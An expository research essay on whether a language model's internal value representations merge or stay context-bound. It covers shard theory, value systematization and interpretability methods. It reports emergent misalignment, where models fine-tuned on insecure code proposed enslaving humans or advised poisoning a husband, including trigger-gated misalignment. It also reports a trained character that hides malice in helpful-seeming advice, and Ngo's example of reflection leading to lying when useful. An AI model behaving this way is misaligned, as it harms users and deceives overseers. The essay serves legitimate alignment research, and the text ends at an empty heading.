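# Testing whether a language model's internal value representations merge or stay context-bound

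## Separate values, general values and the tools for looking inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Its developers first train it on a very large body of text, then train it further to behave as a helpful assistant. After this second stage, the model shows stable tendencies, such as giving true answers and declining some dangerous requests. Each tendency must rest on some pattern of numerical activity inside the network, and interpretability researchers have learned to find and alter a few of these patterns. A value representation is a pattern that tracks what the model favours and also influences what it chooses.

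How general such representations are is still an open question. A model might answer honestly when a patient asks about a drug's side effects, and also report honestly on the bugs in a programmer's code. It may have a single representation of honesty that works in both settings. It may instead have two, one learned from medical conversations and the other from code reviews, with little in common except that an observer would call both "honesty". Each would then be context-bound, meaning that it is active or effective only in some kinds of situation. If later training or a long stretch of reasoning turned the two into a single representation that worked in every setting, they would have merged.

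These cases are hard to tell apart with ordinary testing, because a model with one general honesty value and a model with two separate ones can give identical answers about drugs and about code. The two models should behave differently in a setting that neither kind of training covered, or after someone retrains them to conceal bugs. The difference matters to developers because a safety test covers only some situations, and a good result carries over to the rest only if the value behind the good answers is general.

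### Two accounts of how values are organised

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022 as an account of human values. According to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a postdoctoral researcher, they built it on theories of reinforcement learning in the brain. When a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system responds, and the brain assigns credit to the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or tell a joke. Those thoughts become more likely to recur. After many such events, the person develops an inclination toward the friend's company that becomes active in situations like the ones in which it formed. Pope and Turner call such an influence on decisions a shard.

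Most decisions activate more than one shard. The theory uses bargaining as a metaphor for how these shards influence one choice, each favouring the plans that suit it. It attracted people who work on AI because artificial networks that learn from rewards also strengthen whatever internal computation preceded the reward. The introduction to Pope's episode of the research podcast AXRP (2023) raised two possibilities for very capable AI, that it might coherently optimise for one thing or that it might resemble "a mishmash of contextually activated desires". In the second case, honesty about drugs and honesty about code would start out as separate shards, because separate training events produced them. But the theory also allows for broad shards, because one training event can strengthen the same influence in two situations if the network's activity in them is similar enough.

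*Value systematization* (2023), an essay by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, describes a process that would work against this separateness. In value systematization, an agent comes to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader values. Ngo's clearest human example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians begin with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else and end up caring mainly about total welfare, which absorbs many of those intuitions and overrides some. A milder example is a person who objects to many separate harms to nature and eventually becomes an environmentalist. For AI systems, Ngo imagines that obedience and human morality could turn into the single value of doing what a human would have wanted under ideal conditions, while curiosity and a liking for more tools could turn into a drive for power.

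On this account, two pressures determine how far the process goes. Simplicity favours one broad value over many narrow ones, while conservatism, Ngo's term for preserving existing values and goals, works against this. Gradient descent, which trains a network by many small adjustments, is a plausible source of both, because it changes value representations slowly by default and has a known bias toward simple solutions. Reasoning could add to the pressure toward simplicity, because a model might work through a conflict between two goals and later training might then write the conclusion into its weights. Ngo also describes a reverse process, value concretization, in which a broad value narrows. For example, a model that values resources in general may end up valuing money specifically if it is then trained only in settings where money is the sole resource.

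A commenter under Ngo's essay objected that an agent that cares about three things for their own sake has no reason to switch to a fourth that summarises them. It might use the summary as a shortcut in planning, but it would keep checking the shortcut against the original three. Ngo replied that the original values are usually too vague to check against. Someone with two moral rules that sometimes conflict has no procedure for settling the conflict, and often no definite answer to what counts as lying. A broader value supplies those answers, but adopting it changes the rules it was meant to summarise. Another participant pointed out that the same person could add an exception, so that one rule takes priority in some cases and the other rule in the rest. That suggestion seems important because it shows that an agent can resolve conflicts between its values and still keep them context-bound.

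The difference matters most when an agent reflects on what it values. If reflection only adjusts the balance among separate values, the agent may set honesty aside in a hard case, such as when a blunt answer would badly frighten a patient, but still value it everywhere else. If reflection instead replaces the separate values with a general concern for welfare, the agent stays honest only where honesty serves welfare. Ngo's example is a person who first values honesty for its own sake, then becomes a utilitarian, concludes that honesty is merely useful, and starts to lie whenever lying is more useful. In terms of shards, the bargaining has produced a coalition that leaves some shards with almost no power. For this reason, Ngo is sceptical of arguments from shards that AI risk is very unlikely, but also concedes that value systematization is speculative.

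According to the essay, a model's internal representation of good behaviour need not change very much when the model stops valuing that behaviour in itself and starts treating it as a means to something else. A researcher who checked only whether an honesty representation was present could therefore find it intact before and after the change. Detecting the change requires tools that also show what the representation does.

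### What each tool can show

Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. For each piece of text, the network keeps a vector called the residual stream, and every layer reads from this vector and adds its result to it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, describes the stream as a shared communication channel among the parts of the network. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the vector has 4,096 entries. A recording of the stream captures what later layers can read at that point, but the entries have no labels.

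To interpret a model's activations, researchers usually look for directions, which are vectors along which some property appears to vary. This approach is based on the linear representation hypothesis. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) explains that, under this hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction, concepts combine by adding their vectors, and a vector's length gives the concept's intensity. There is good evidence that some concepts behave this way, and also evidence that in some models not all of them do. A simple way to get a candidate honesty direction is to average the activations over a set of honest answers and subtract the average over a set of dishonest answers. On its own, the resulting vector shows only that the two sets differ, and they may differ in tone or topic as well as in honesty.

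Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. For vectors u and v, it is the dot product u·v divided by the product of their lengths, so it equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of magnitude about 0.016, or 1/√4,096. A cosine of 0.2 between a medical honesty direction and a coding honesty direction would be far above chance, but the directions would still be far from identical. Chance is too lenient a standard, though, because activations in real models tend to crowd into a small part of the space, which can make even unrelated directions similar. A fair null baseline therefore uses control directions from the same model.

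Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, but it doesn't show whether they have the same function. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) cites work by other groups in which geometrically distinct directions controlled refusal, a model's declining of a request, with similar side effects. Two honesty directions could likewise have a low cosine similarity and still influence the same decisions.

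A probe is a small, usually linear model that predicts a property from the language model's activations. The common logistic form computes w·h + b from the activation vector h and converts the result into a probability, such as the probability that an answer is honest. Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b on labelled examples and test the predictions on new ones. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information in a form the probe can use. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) warns that high accuracy does not show that the language model uses this information, since a probe can detect information that does not affect the rest of the network.

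Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations, so that h becomes h + αv, and the researcher observes how the model's output changes. A change in behaviour shows that the behaviour is sensitive to that edit, but not that the model ordinarily uses the direction to produce it. Che and Li tested whether steering results reflect a feature's ordinary role, using a published internal feature in Google's Gemma 2 2B that tends to be active when a question concerns something unknown to the model. Strong steering with this feature raised the share of such questions on which the model declined to give a substantive answer from 33% to 79%. When they instead set the feature, at a single position in the text, to a high value from its normal range, the share rose by 1.5 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Setting it at the same position to a value beyond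 any they had observed in unedited text raised the share by 12 points. Strong edits can evidently cause responses that the feature's ordinary variation does not.

Ablation removes a direction from a model's activations. For a unit vector v, it replaces the activation h with h − (v·h)v, which has no component along v. If the behaviour weakens, it depended on that direction under the conditions of the test. A null result is harder to interpret, because another part of the network may carry the same information or compensate for the loss. In Llama 3.1 8B, Che and Li took the value along a direction for unknown topics from questions about unknown things and copied it into matched questions about known things. This reproduced 89% of the normal difference in how often the model declined to answer, while the reverse swap removed only 7% of it. Gemma showed the opposite pattern, with 27% for the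 first swap and 61% for the second. The effect also depends on the extent of the edit. When they set a refusal direction to zero at one layer and one position, refusals fell by 5 percentage points, compared with 45 points when they ablated it at every layer and position.

Unlike the methods above, sparse autoencoders don't require the researcher to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. The design rests on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model can store more concepts than it has dimensions as long as each concept is seldom active. Each entry, or feature, is active on few inputs, and a researcher reads those inputs to guess what it stands for. A related tool, the crosscoder, learns one dictionary for several layers or several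 models at once (*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, 2026), so it is well suited to comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. A feature shows only that a pattern recurs in the activations, and the researcher needs steering or ablation to find out whether that pattern affects behaviour.

The dictionaries also reproduce a model's activations imperfectly. Sharkey and colleagues report that replacing activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features reduced its ability to predict text to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. A dictionary's features depend on the text it was trained on. Autoencoders trained on chat transcripts had good features for refusing harmful requests, which those trained on general text mostly lacked. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites recent evaluations in which autoencoders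 did not consistently beat simple linear methods at reading out a known property.

Another weakness, feature splitting, makes questions about merging especially hard to answer. A larger dictionary often divides one broad feature into several narrow ones. Separate features for honesty in medicine and honesty in code could therefore come from two representations in the model, or just from the size of the dictionary.

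### Emergent misalignment

Much of the evidence on merging comes from emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples begins to behave badly in unrelated situations. Jan Betley, a researcher at the nonprofit Truthful AI, and colleagues came across it while studying whether models can describe their own learned behaviour. They first reported it in February 2025 and published the work in *Nature* in January 2026. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and receives code with a security flaw. No label or warning marked the code as unsafe. When the team asked the fine-tuned model to rate the security of its code from 1 to 100, it answered 15. It rated its own alignment with human values at 40, which prompted the team to test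 it on subjects other than code.

The answers included proposals that AI should enslave humans and advice to poison a husband. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the *Nature* paper, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It gave misaligned answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, against 0% for the original model. That set had eight questions. On the team's wider set of 48, the rate was 5.9%, according to Quanta Magazine. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how far the effect reached, since the eight questions were a selection.

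Betley's team used several control datasets to find out what caused the misalignment. Owain Evans, the group's leader, reported in a 2025 talk, *Emergent Misalignment*, that training on secure code produced none. In another control, the code was still insecure, but the user asked for flawed code and gave a reason, such as needing examples for a computer security class. Misalignment then practically disappeared. However, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues later found in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that it returns in GPT-4.1 when the test questions resemble the training prompts. Flawed code alone therefore does not explain the broad misalignment. Betley, Tan and colleagues conclude in their conference slides, *Emergent Misalignment*, that the data must implicitly carry malicious intent.

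The team also compared the insecure-code model with a jailbroken one, which had learned to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code model still refused most such requests, but it volunteered malicious answers to harmless questions. A theory that the model has a single all-purpose value has to explain why its bad behaviour spread far beyond code but left some of its good behaviour intact.

The result also holds outside GPT-4o. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the insecure-code training on four models, including GPT-4.1 and the open model Qwen3.5-397B, and alignment scores on the eight questions fell in all four. Some smaller models are less affected. Quanta Magazine reports that GPT-4o mini showed no misalignment unless the questions asked for code.

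The misalignment also depended on context in other ways. According to Evans, all the models gave more misaligned answers when the team placed the same questions inside a template that looked like the coding prompts. When the team trained a model to write insecure code only after a trigger phrase, the broad misalignment also appeared only after the trigger. In a base model, one that has had no training as an assistant, the effect was tied largely to the role of assistant. In the slides by Betley and colleagues, this model gave misaligned answers 58% of the time after training on insecure code when the transcript labelled the speakers as a user and an assistant, and under 6% when it labelled both as users. After training on secure code, both figures were below 3%.

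Evans's tentative explanation is that each training example makes the assistant slightly more malicious, because a malicious assistant is more likely than a well-meaning one to write insecure code. Malice confined to coding questions would fit the training data equally well, but no example rewards good behaviour elsewhere, so nothing confines the change to code. Consistent with this account, the rate of misaligned answers rose gradually during training, along with the rate of insecure code. In an interview, 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans adds that an assistant who is malicious about Python and ethical about everything else would be a very odd character, with hardly any precedent in the text from which the model first learned. Generally bad characters are more common in that text, and *Persona Features Control Emergent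 Misalignment* (2025), from researchers at OpenAI, traced the effect to internal features for such characters. Evans considers the explanation incomplete, since neural networks can also learn a narrow habit and keep it narrow.

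## What merging and separation would each look like inside a network

Suppose developers take a model that is honest with both patients and programmers and fine-tune it on medical conversations, rewarding extra candour. The effect on its code reviews depends on how the network represents honesty. It could do so in at least five ways, and no single measurement can distinguish all of them.

A researcher could take four measurements before and after the fine-tuning. The first is the cosine similarity between the honesty direction found in medical conversations and the one found in code reviews. The second is how well a probe trained on medical answers works on code. The third is whether ablating the medical direction while the model reviews code makes it start to hide bugs. The fourth is the model's ordinary behaviour in both settings and in new ones.

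### Five cases

The two honesty directions may be separate before the training and stay separate afterwards. If so, making the model more candid with patients should not change its code reviews, and removing the medical direction should have little effect on those reviews.

Alternatively, the model may already have one honesty direction that works in both settings. Fine-tuning would then only amplify it, and the model would become more candid about code as well without any merging. To establish this, the researcher has to find the direction in the original model. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, extracted persona subspaces from the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any training on bad advice. But that model had already learned to act as an assistant, and Nadaf notes that this leaves the origin of the structure open. The earlier training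 could have merged separate representations before fine-tuning amplified the result.

Merging in the strict sense requires separate directions in the original model and a single direction that performs both functions afterwards. The cosine between the directions and the probe transfer should both rise. Ablating the medical direction, which at first made no difference to code reviews, should begin to reduce honesty there. The size of the weight change would be a poor guide to whether merging had occurred. In *Value systematization*, Ngo points out that systematization might preserve most goals but greatly change the relationships between them, such as which goal serves which. He would prefer to measure which circuits, or working parts of the network, caused a given output.

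In the fourth case, the model has one direction and a gate that lets that direction affect behaviour only in some contexts. The model might represent honesty identically in both settings but act on it only with patients. A probe trained in one setting would work well in the other, and a researcher who ran only this test would conclude that the value is general.

The last possibility is a shared scale for how good an option is for the model in its present situation. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, call such a representation evaluative, as when a model represents an ice cream as good rather than only describing it as cold. They trained a probe on the choices that Google's Gemma 3 27B made between tasks as an ordinary assistant, then steered the model along the probe's direction under other personas. Steering along this one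 direction appeared to strengthen very different values, making an evil persona more evil and a contrarian one more contrarian.

A scale like this can look merged or opposed depending on how the researcher labels the data. For example, if the scale is a vector s, the model might score an honest answer +1 and a dishonest one −1 with patients, and do the reverse with programmers. Subtracting the average activation for rejected answers from the average for preferred ones gives 2s in both settings, so the cosine between the two results is 1. Subtracting the average for dishonest answers from the average for honest ones gives 2s with patients and −2s with programmers, so the cosine is −1. For a similar reason, good transfer between personas that want much the same things is weak evidence of a shared scale. Gilg and colleagues therefore compare how well their probe does on each new persona with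 how well it would do if it only predicted what the assistant prefers.

A shared scale may not track liking. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) built an axis in the open model Qwen3-8B from 300 synthetic conversations. In each, an assistant had to guess a hidden rule for rewriting paragraphs, such as including a dash, and received +1 or −1 after every attempt. The axis is the average activation just after the assistant satisfies a rule it has worked out, minus the average just before. Steering the model toward the high end made it backtrack less on maths problems and write fewer comments in its code.

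They also fine-tuned 50 copies of the model, each to prefer a particular word. The preferred word then had the highest value among the options in 36.2% of trials, up from 21%. When they told some of these copies to use the word in variable names, the copies wrote code with fewer comments, as if they were more confident in it. Preference for a word and confidence in code had moved along the same axis, but it would be odd to say they had merged into one value. Raising the value of an option in the user's list did not make the model pick it more often. This suggests that the axis tracks the model's confidence in its own course of action rather than how desirable an option is.

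*A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an axis derived from value judgments that also encodes agreement with factual statements. If a model has such an axis, a probe for approval might transfer from medicine to code simply because it detects agreement.

The table gives the pattern to expect in each case. "Baseline" means the similarity of control directions from the same model.

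| Case | Cosine between contexts, before and after training | Probe transfer | Ablating the medical direction during code review | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate directions | Near baseline both times | Poor both times | Little effect | Training in one context leaves the other as it was |
| Existing direction, amplified | Above baseline before training; stays level or rises | Works before training as well as after | Honesty about code falls, even with a direction taken from the original model | Both contexts change together |
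| Fusion | Near baseline before, high after | Poor before, good after | Little effect before; honesty falls after | Contexts change independently before training and together after it |
| One direction behind a gate | High wherever the signal is strong enough to measure | Good for the internal signal, poor for predicting behaviour | Little effect if the gate is closed for code | Appears only where the gate is open |
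| Shared scale | High for "preferred"; anything from −1 to 1 for "honest" | Good for preferences; may fail or reverse for honesty | Disturbs choices of many kinds | Different contexts can express opposite values |

A model may fit more than one row, because each row is best read as describing what a particular direction does, and one network may contain several kinds of direction. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that general and context-specific directions for truth exist side by side. If a probe fails to transfer, there may still be a general direction that the search missed. High similarity between two probes also does not rule out context-specific directions alongside the general one.

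### What a cosine can hide

A small example shows why the cosine column is not enough on its own. If the medical direction is (1, 0, 0) and the code direction is (0, 1, 0), their cosine is 0. Suppose training adds the same component, (0, 0, 2), to both, so that they become (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2). Their dot product is now 4 and each has length √5, so their cosine is 4/5, or 0.8, even though their private components, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), have not changed.

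This counts as merging if the shared third component now drives honesty in both settings and the private components are only left over. If the private components still drive honesty, the third could be something as trivial as a more formal tone. Ablating the direction (0, 0, 1) would distinguish the two cases, because it removes the shared component and leaves the private ones.

Ablating the whole medical direction is a less clean test. Projecting the medical direction (1, 0, 2) out of the code direction (0, 1, 2) leaves (−0.8, 1, 0.4), which has 36% of the original squared length. Its second entry, the part private to code, is still 1. Honesty about code could therefore survive the ablation even though the two directions have a cosine of 0.8.

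Amplification can produce the same rise in the cosine as fusion. Suppose the original directions were (1, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0.5), which already share a weak common part. Their cosine is 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. If training only makes the common part four times as strong, the directions again become (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2), and the cosine again reaches 0.8. The two cases differ only in whether the original model already had the common part, so the researcher has to look for it there.

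A gate creates the reverse problem. Suppose medical questions produce the vector (0, 0, 2), code questions produce (0, 0, 0.5), and later layers give candid answers only when the third entry exceeds 1. The cosine between the two vectors is 1, because cosine ignores length, but the model is candid only on medical questions. Steering would reveal this kind of gate, since adding (0, 0, 1) during a code review raises the third entry to 1.5 and makes the model candid. A second kind of gate makes later layers use the honesty direction only when a separate signal marks the conversation as medical. Strengthening the honesty direction then has no effect on code reviews, and the researcher has to find and change that signal.

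Ordinary cosine also gives every dimension equal weight, whether or not the model's activations vary along it. Ying and colleagues correct for this by weighting the comparison with Σ, the covariance matrix of the test data. For probe directions a and b, they compute aᵀΣb divided by √(aᵀΣa)·√(bᵀΣb), and they find that this predicts probe transfer much better than ordinary cosine does. With this weighting, the same two directions can be nearly identical on one dataset and nearly unrelated on another. For example, suppose the activations vary independently along the three axes, with a variance of 1 along the first two. If the variance along the third is 9, the earlier directions (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2) have a weighted cosine of 36/37, or about 0.97. If it is 0.01, their weighted cosine is 0.04/1.04, or about 0.04.

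### How much overlap chance produces

Researchers often compare subspaces instead of single directions, since a value may take up several dimensions. A standard way to measure the overlap between two subspaces is to take k perpendicular unit vectors spanning each one, add up the squared cosines between every vector in one set and every vector in the other, and divide by k. The result is 1 when the subspaces coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. For single directions, the overlap is the squared cosine of the angle between them, so an overlap of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees.

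A random unit vector in d dimensions has a squared length of 1, so each axis accounts for 1/d of it on average. A subspace of k dimensions therefore captures k/d on average. For two random subspaces of rank 4 in the 5,120-dimensional residual stream of Qwen2.5-14B, the chance level of overlap is 4/5120, or about 0.00078.

Almost any meaningful contrast will overlap across subjects by more than chance. Nadaf built rank-4 subspaces for the difference between formal and casual style in four subject areas, and they overlapped by 0.801, about a thousand times the chance level. They also overlapped more than the subspaces for reckless and careful personas, which were the study's main focus. This is unsurprising, because formal language looks much the same in medicine as in code. Any contrast that hardly depends on the subject will score high, so a high overlap is not enough to show that a contrast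 represents a value.

The analysis itself can also raise the similarity expected by chance. When Nadaf compared how three separately fine-tuned models had shifted, the theoretical chance level for the similarity of their directions was 0.014. Random weight changes matched to the real ones gave 0.11 after the same processing, because subtracting one common direction from all three leaves remainders that correlate even when the models share nothing. A result of 0.1 would therefore be well above the theoretical level but slightly below what the procedure produces from noise.

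### An early search for contextual goals

Before most of this work on language models, a team supervised by Alex Turner, who helped originate shard theory, looked for contextual goals in a much simpler network. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, 2023) studied a 3.5-million-parameter network that takes an image of a maze as input and moves a mouse through it. Other researchers had trained the network with rewards for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the top-right 5×5 region during training. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right.

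The team examined about 5,000 mazes with a fork where one path led to the cheese and the other toward the corner. They predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese from three distances: the path length from the fork to the cheese, the straight-line distance between those two points, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner. These predictions were 82.4% accurate, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese. The choice of goal therefore depended on the situation in a partly predictable way.

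Halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, called channels. In eleven of them, high values appeared where the cheese was in the maze. The team replaced the contents of these channels with activations from other mazes. This changed the most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Setting just one of the 32,768 activations to a high value often drew the mouse to the matching spot. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so the network must have had other cheese-seeking mechanisms that the team did not find.

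They also computed a "cheese vector", the activations with cheese in the maze minus those without it, and a similar vector for the top-right corner. Subtracting the cheese vector made the mouse much less likely to choose the cheese, and adding the corner vector made it more likely to choose the corner. Doing both at once produced both effects, which surprised the team but is what one would expect if the directions were separate. However, the opposite edits, adding the cheese vector or subtracting the corner vector, did almost nothing.

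It is less clear that these were representations of goals. Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) first announced the results in a blog post, also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, where a commenter asked why one of the channels should count as part of a motivation when it might simply encode where the cheese is. Turner replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for whatever part of the computation draws the mouse to a target that tracks the cheese, and that any motivation will look like plain mechanism when examined closely. The post's results partly support the commenter. A cheese vector from one maze usually worked in another only if the cheese was in the same place or nearby, as though the edit stopped the network from detecting the cheese rather than from seeking it.

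A follow-up study, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023), found that many channels in the last convolutional layer amount to instructions to go up, down, left or right. These channels pointed to the cheese when it was in the familiar region, and often to the top right when it was elsewhere. Different goals therefore seem to share an output stage, and a researcher who probed only that stage could mistake them for a single goal. The maze network most resembles the case, among the five, of separate directions whose influence depends on the situation. None of these experiments followed the network through training, so they can't show whether any goals merged or split along the way.

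### Can the measurements separate the two accounts?

Fabien Roger, commenting on an essay about shard theory, doubted that the theory predicts anything beyond what the explanation "a neural network learned this" already predicts. He drew a comparison with AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which uses a network to estimate the value of a position. Shard theory seemed to him to replace that network with a collection of shards, but neural networks already often learn context-dependent behaviour, and he expected AlphaGo's value network to be very context-dependent.

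The maze project offers a partial answer. Before it began, Turner proposed testing whether the straight-line distance to the cheese would affect the mouse's choice even after controlling for the length of the path. For an agent that simply maximised discounted reward, only the path length would matter. The straight-line distance did have an effect, and the prediction was more specific than general context-dependence because it named the feature of the context that would matter. The team also expected the mouse to be less likely to choose the cheese when the fork was farther from the corner, since such forks resembled the training situations less, but the full analysis found the opposite. The straight-line effect could also have another explanation. This type of network combines information from neighbouring parts of the image first, so visual closeness might matter regardless of past rewards.

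Roger's objection therefore seems largely right about a single snapshot of a network. Separate directions or a gate would fit shard theory, but also almost any account in which networks learn from context. Since the theory also allows broad shards, one general direction would not refute it. The two accounts differ more over whether separate values later merge. *What should we think about shard theory*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the theory describes the decisions of current language models fairly well, but that greater coherence seems to be the default result of more intelligence and reflection. Testing that requires repeating the same measurements on one model at several stages to see whether directions that were once separate merge.

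Even then, bargaining among separate values could produce a shared direction. In the discussion under Ngo's essay, one participant modelled a person with two conflicting values as maximising their sum, u₁ + u₂. Ngo rejected this as a description of people who follow moral rules, but a sum is plausible in a transformer, since the residual stream is a running sum and the model must produce one answer. A direction that carries the total could then be active in every context while the values that contribute to it stay separate. Ablating that direction would disrupt choices in every context, just as it would if the values had merged.

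Researchers can distinguish merged values from separate ones by intervening on the values before they are added together. Suppose that a blunt answer to a patient scores 3 for honesty and −1 for kindness, a total of 2, while a gentler and vaguer answer scores 1 and 2, a total of 3, so the model gives the vaguer answer. If the values are separate and a researcher ablates kindness, the totals become 3 and 1, and the model gives the blunt answer. The same ablation should change nothing in a code review where kindness is not at stake. If the values had merged completely, the researcher could not ablate kindness separately.

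The same participant said a value can also disappear because the others always outweigh it. An agent can drop such a value to save computation without changing any of its decisions. A researcher would then find one direction where there had been two, and might wrongly report a merger. To tell the two cases apart, the researcher can check whether the surviving direction has taken on any of the lost direction's effects on decisions. This happens only in a merger, because a value that was always outweighed had no such effects.

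## Probes trained in one context and tested in another

The most direct way to look for a general value representation is to train a probe in one context and apply it in another. Gilg and colleagues did this by applying their preference probe while the model played personas other than the assistant, including one that enjoys cruelty. The probe should predict the active persona's preferences if the personas share a preference representation, and should either fail or keep predicting the assistant's choices if each persona has its own.

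### From choices to a probe

The team gathered 6,000 tasks from five public collections, which included real requests to ChatGPT, competition maths problems and harmful requests. They gave the tasks in pairs to two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, and had each model choose which one to complete. The order within each pair was random, so a tendency to pick the first option would not favour any particular task.

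The team used these choices to estimate a utility for each task, a number for how strongly the language model favours it. They fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats each utility as a noisy quantity with mean μ and variance σ². In its standard form, the probability of choosing task i over task j is Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ)/√(σᵢ² + σⱼ²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two variances add up to 1 and task i's mean is one point higher than task j's, the language model should pick task i about 84% of the time.

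The probe predicts a task's utility as w·x + b, where x is the residual stream at the marker that ends the user's turn. Gilg and colleagues call w the preference vector. They fitted the probe on 4,000 tasks, used another 1,000 to set how strongly to penalise large weights, and tested it on the last 1,000. Its predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.867 on Gemma and 0.943 on Qwen. To check whether the probe had only learned which topics the model likes, they sorted the tasks into 14 topics and repeatedly trained on 13 and tested on the one left out. The correlations fell only slightly, to 0.834 on Gemma and 0.872 on Qwen.

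A task's content is a good predictor of how much an assistant will like it, even on a new topic. To measure how well content alone predicts this, the team fitted a second linear probe to the output of a text encoder, a separate network that turns a text into a vector representing its meaning. The probes on both models beat this baseline, and the margin grew on unseen topics. The baseline also captures some evaluation, because the team fitted its probe to the same utilities and ordinary language is full of judgments of good and bad.

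Better evidence comes from keeping the task fixed and changing the model's preferences. Instructions such as "You adore cheese" changed the probe's scores for cheese-related tasks, and these changes correlated at about 0.95 with changes in the model's choices. A harder test used pairs of ten-sentence biographies that differed in one sentence, which made the character either fascinated or bored by a particular subject. Out of 50 tasks, the one on that subject showed the largest difference in probe score in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen. Both biographies mention the subject, so the mention alone can't explain the difference.

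### Personas with different preferences

For the main test, the team wanted personas with clearly different preferences, so they measured the preferences of a larger set and picked personas from different clusters. They chose a mathematician, a power-seeking strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, an AI called Aura that believes it has experiences, and an evil character called Damien Kross. All of these tests used Gemma.

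The evil persona's utilities correlated with the assistant's at −0.146. When the team applied the probe trained on the assistant to activations from the evil persona, the probe's predictions correlated with the evil persona's utilities at +0.243. A probe that had learned only the assistant's preferences would have kept predicting the assistant's ranking and scored about −0.146, so the correlation between the two sets of utilities is the baseline for this test.

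The probe beat this baseline for all six personas. Probes trained on each of the other personas did too, so the result held in all 42 combinations of training and test persona. The average correlation was about 0.44. Small improvements over the baseline are limited evidence of a shared representation, because noise in the measured utilities pulls the correlation between them toward zero. A probe that smooths out some of this noise could beat the baseline without any shared representation. Smoothing can't turn a negative correlation into a positive one, so the evil persona is the most informative case. The probe's correlation there was only 0.243, which accounts for about 6% of the variance in that persona's utilities.

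The probe's scores for harmful content changed too. The team took 500 harmful requests, each with a harmless counterpart on the same topic, and inserted compliant answers as if the model had written them. At the end of the answer in Gemma, the probe scored the harmful answers 4.52 points lower than the harmless ones with the assistant, but 1.15 points higher with the evil persona. The text-encoder probe scored the harmful answers lower in both cases, by 3.23 and 1.01 points. At the end of the request in Gemma, and at both positions in Qwen, the gap shrank toward zero but did not reverse.

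Steering had much larger effects. At layer 23 of Gemma, Gilg and colleagues added the preference vector to the text of one task and subtracted it from the text of the other. The assistant's chance of choosing a task rose from about 1% with the strongest push against it to 99% with the strongest push for it. A random direction of the same size had no effect. For the other six personas, the same vector raised the chance from about 5% to 95% on average. It could make the evil persona choose a harmless task over a harmful one, so it does more than strengthen obedience to the persona's instructions. They acknowledge that the vector might still work partly by making one task more salient.

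These effects depend on where and how the researcher intervenes. An earlier write-up of the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, reported that steering shifted choices by only about 17% on borderline tasks. In the later work, the effect was concentrated in layers 17 to 26, and steering just one of the two tasks roughly halved it.

In open-ended conversation, steering along the vector raised the evil persona's evilness rating from 3.14 to 4.9, while the assistant's stayed near the bottom of the scale at every steering strength. The vector therefore seems to represent something closer to approval than to evil itself, and the active persona determines what is approved of.

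Prompted personas might share a representation simply because the same weights produce them all. To test this, the team used eleven characters that other researchers had trained into the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, ranging from sarcastic and poetic characters to a misaligned one that hides malice in apparently helpful advice. For all eleven, the predictions of a probe trained on the standard model had a higher correlation with the character's utilities than the standard model's own utilities did. For the misaligned character, the correlation was 0.25 with the probe's predictions and −0.14 with the standard model's utilities. The comparison used the best of five layers for each character, which favours the probe, but that advantage seems too small to explain such a large difference.

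### Where transfer breaks down

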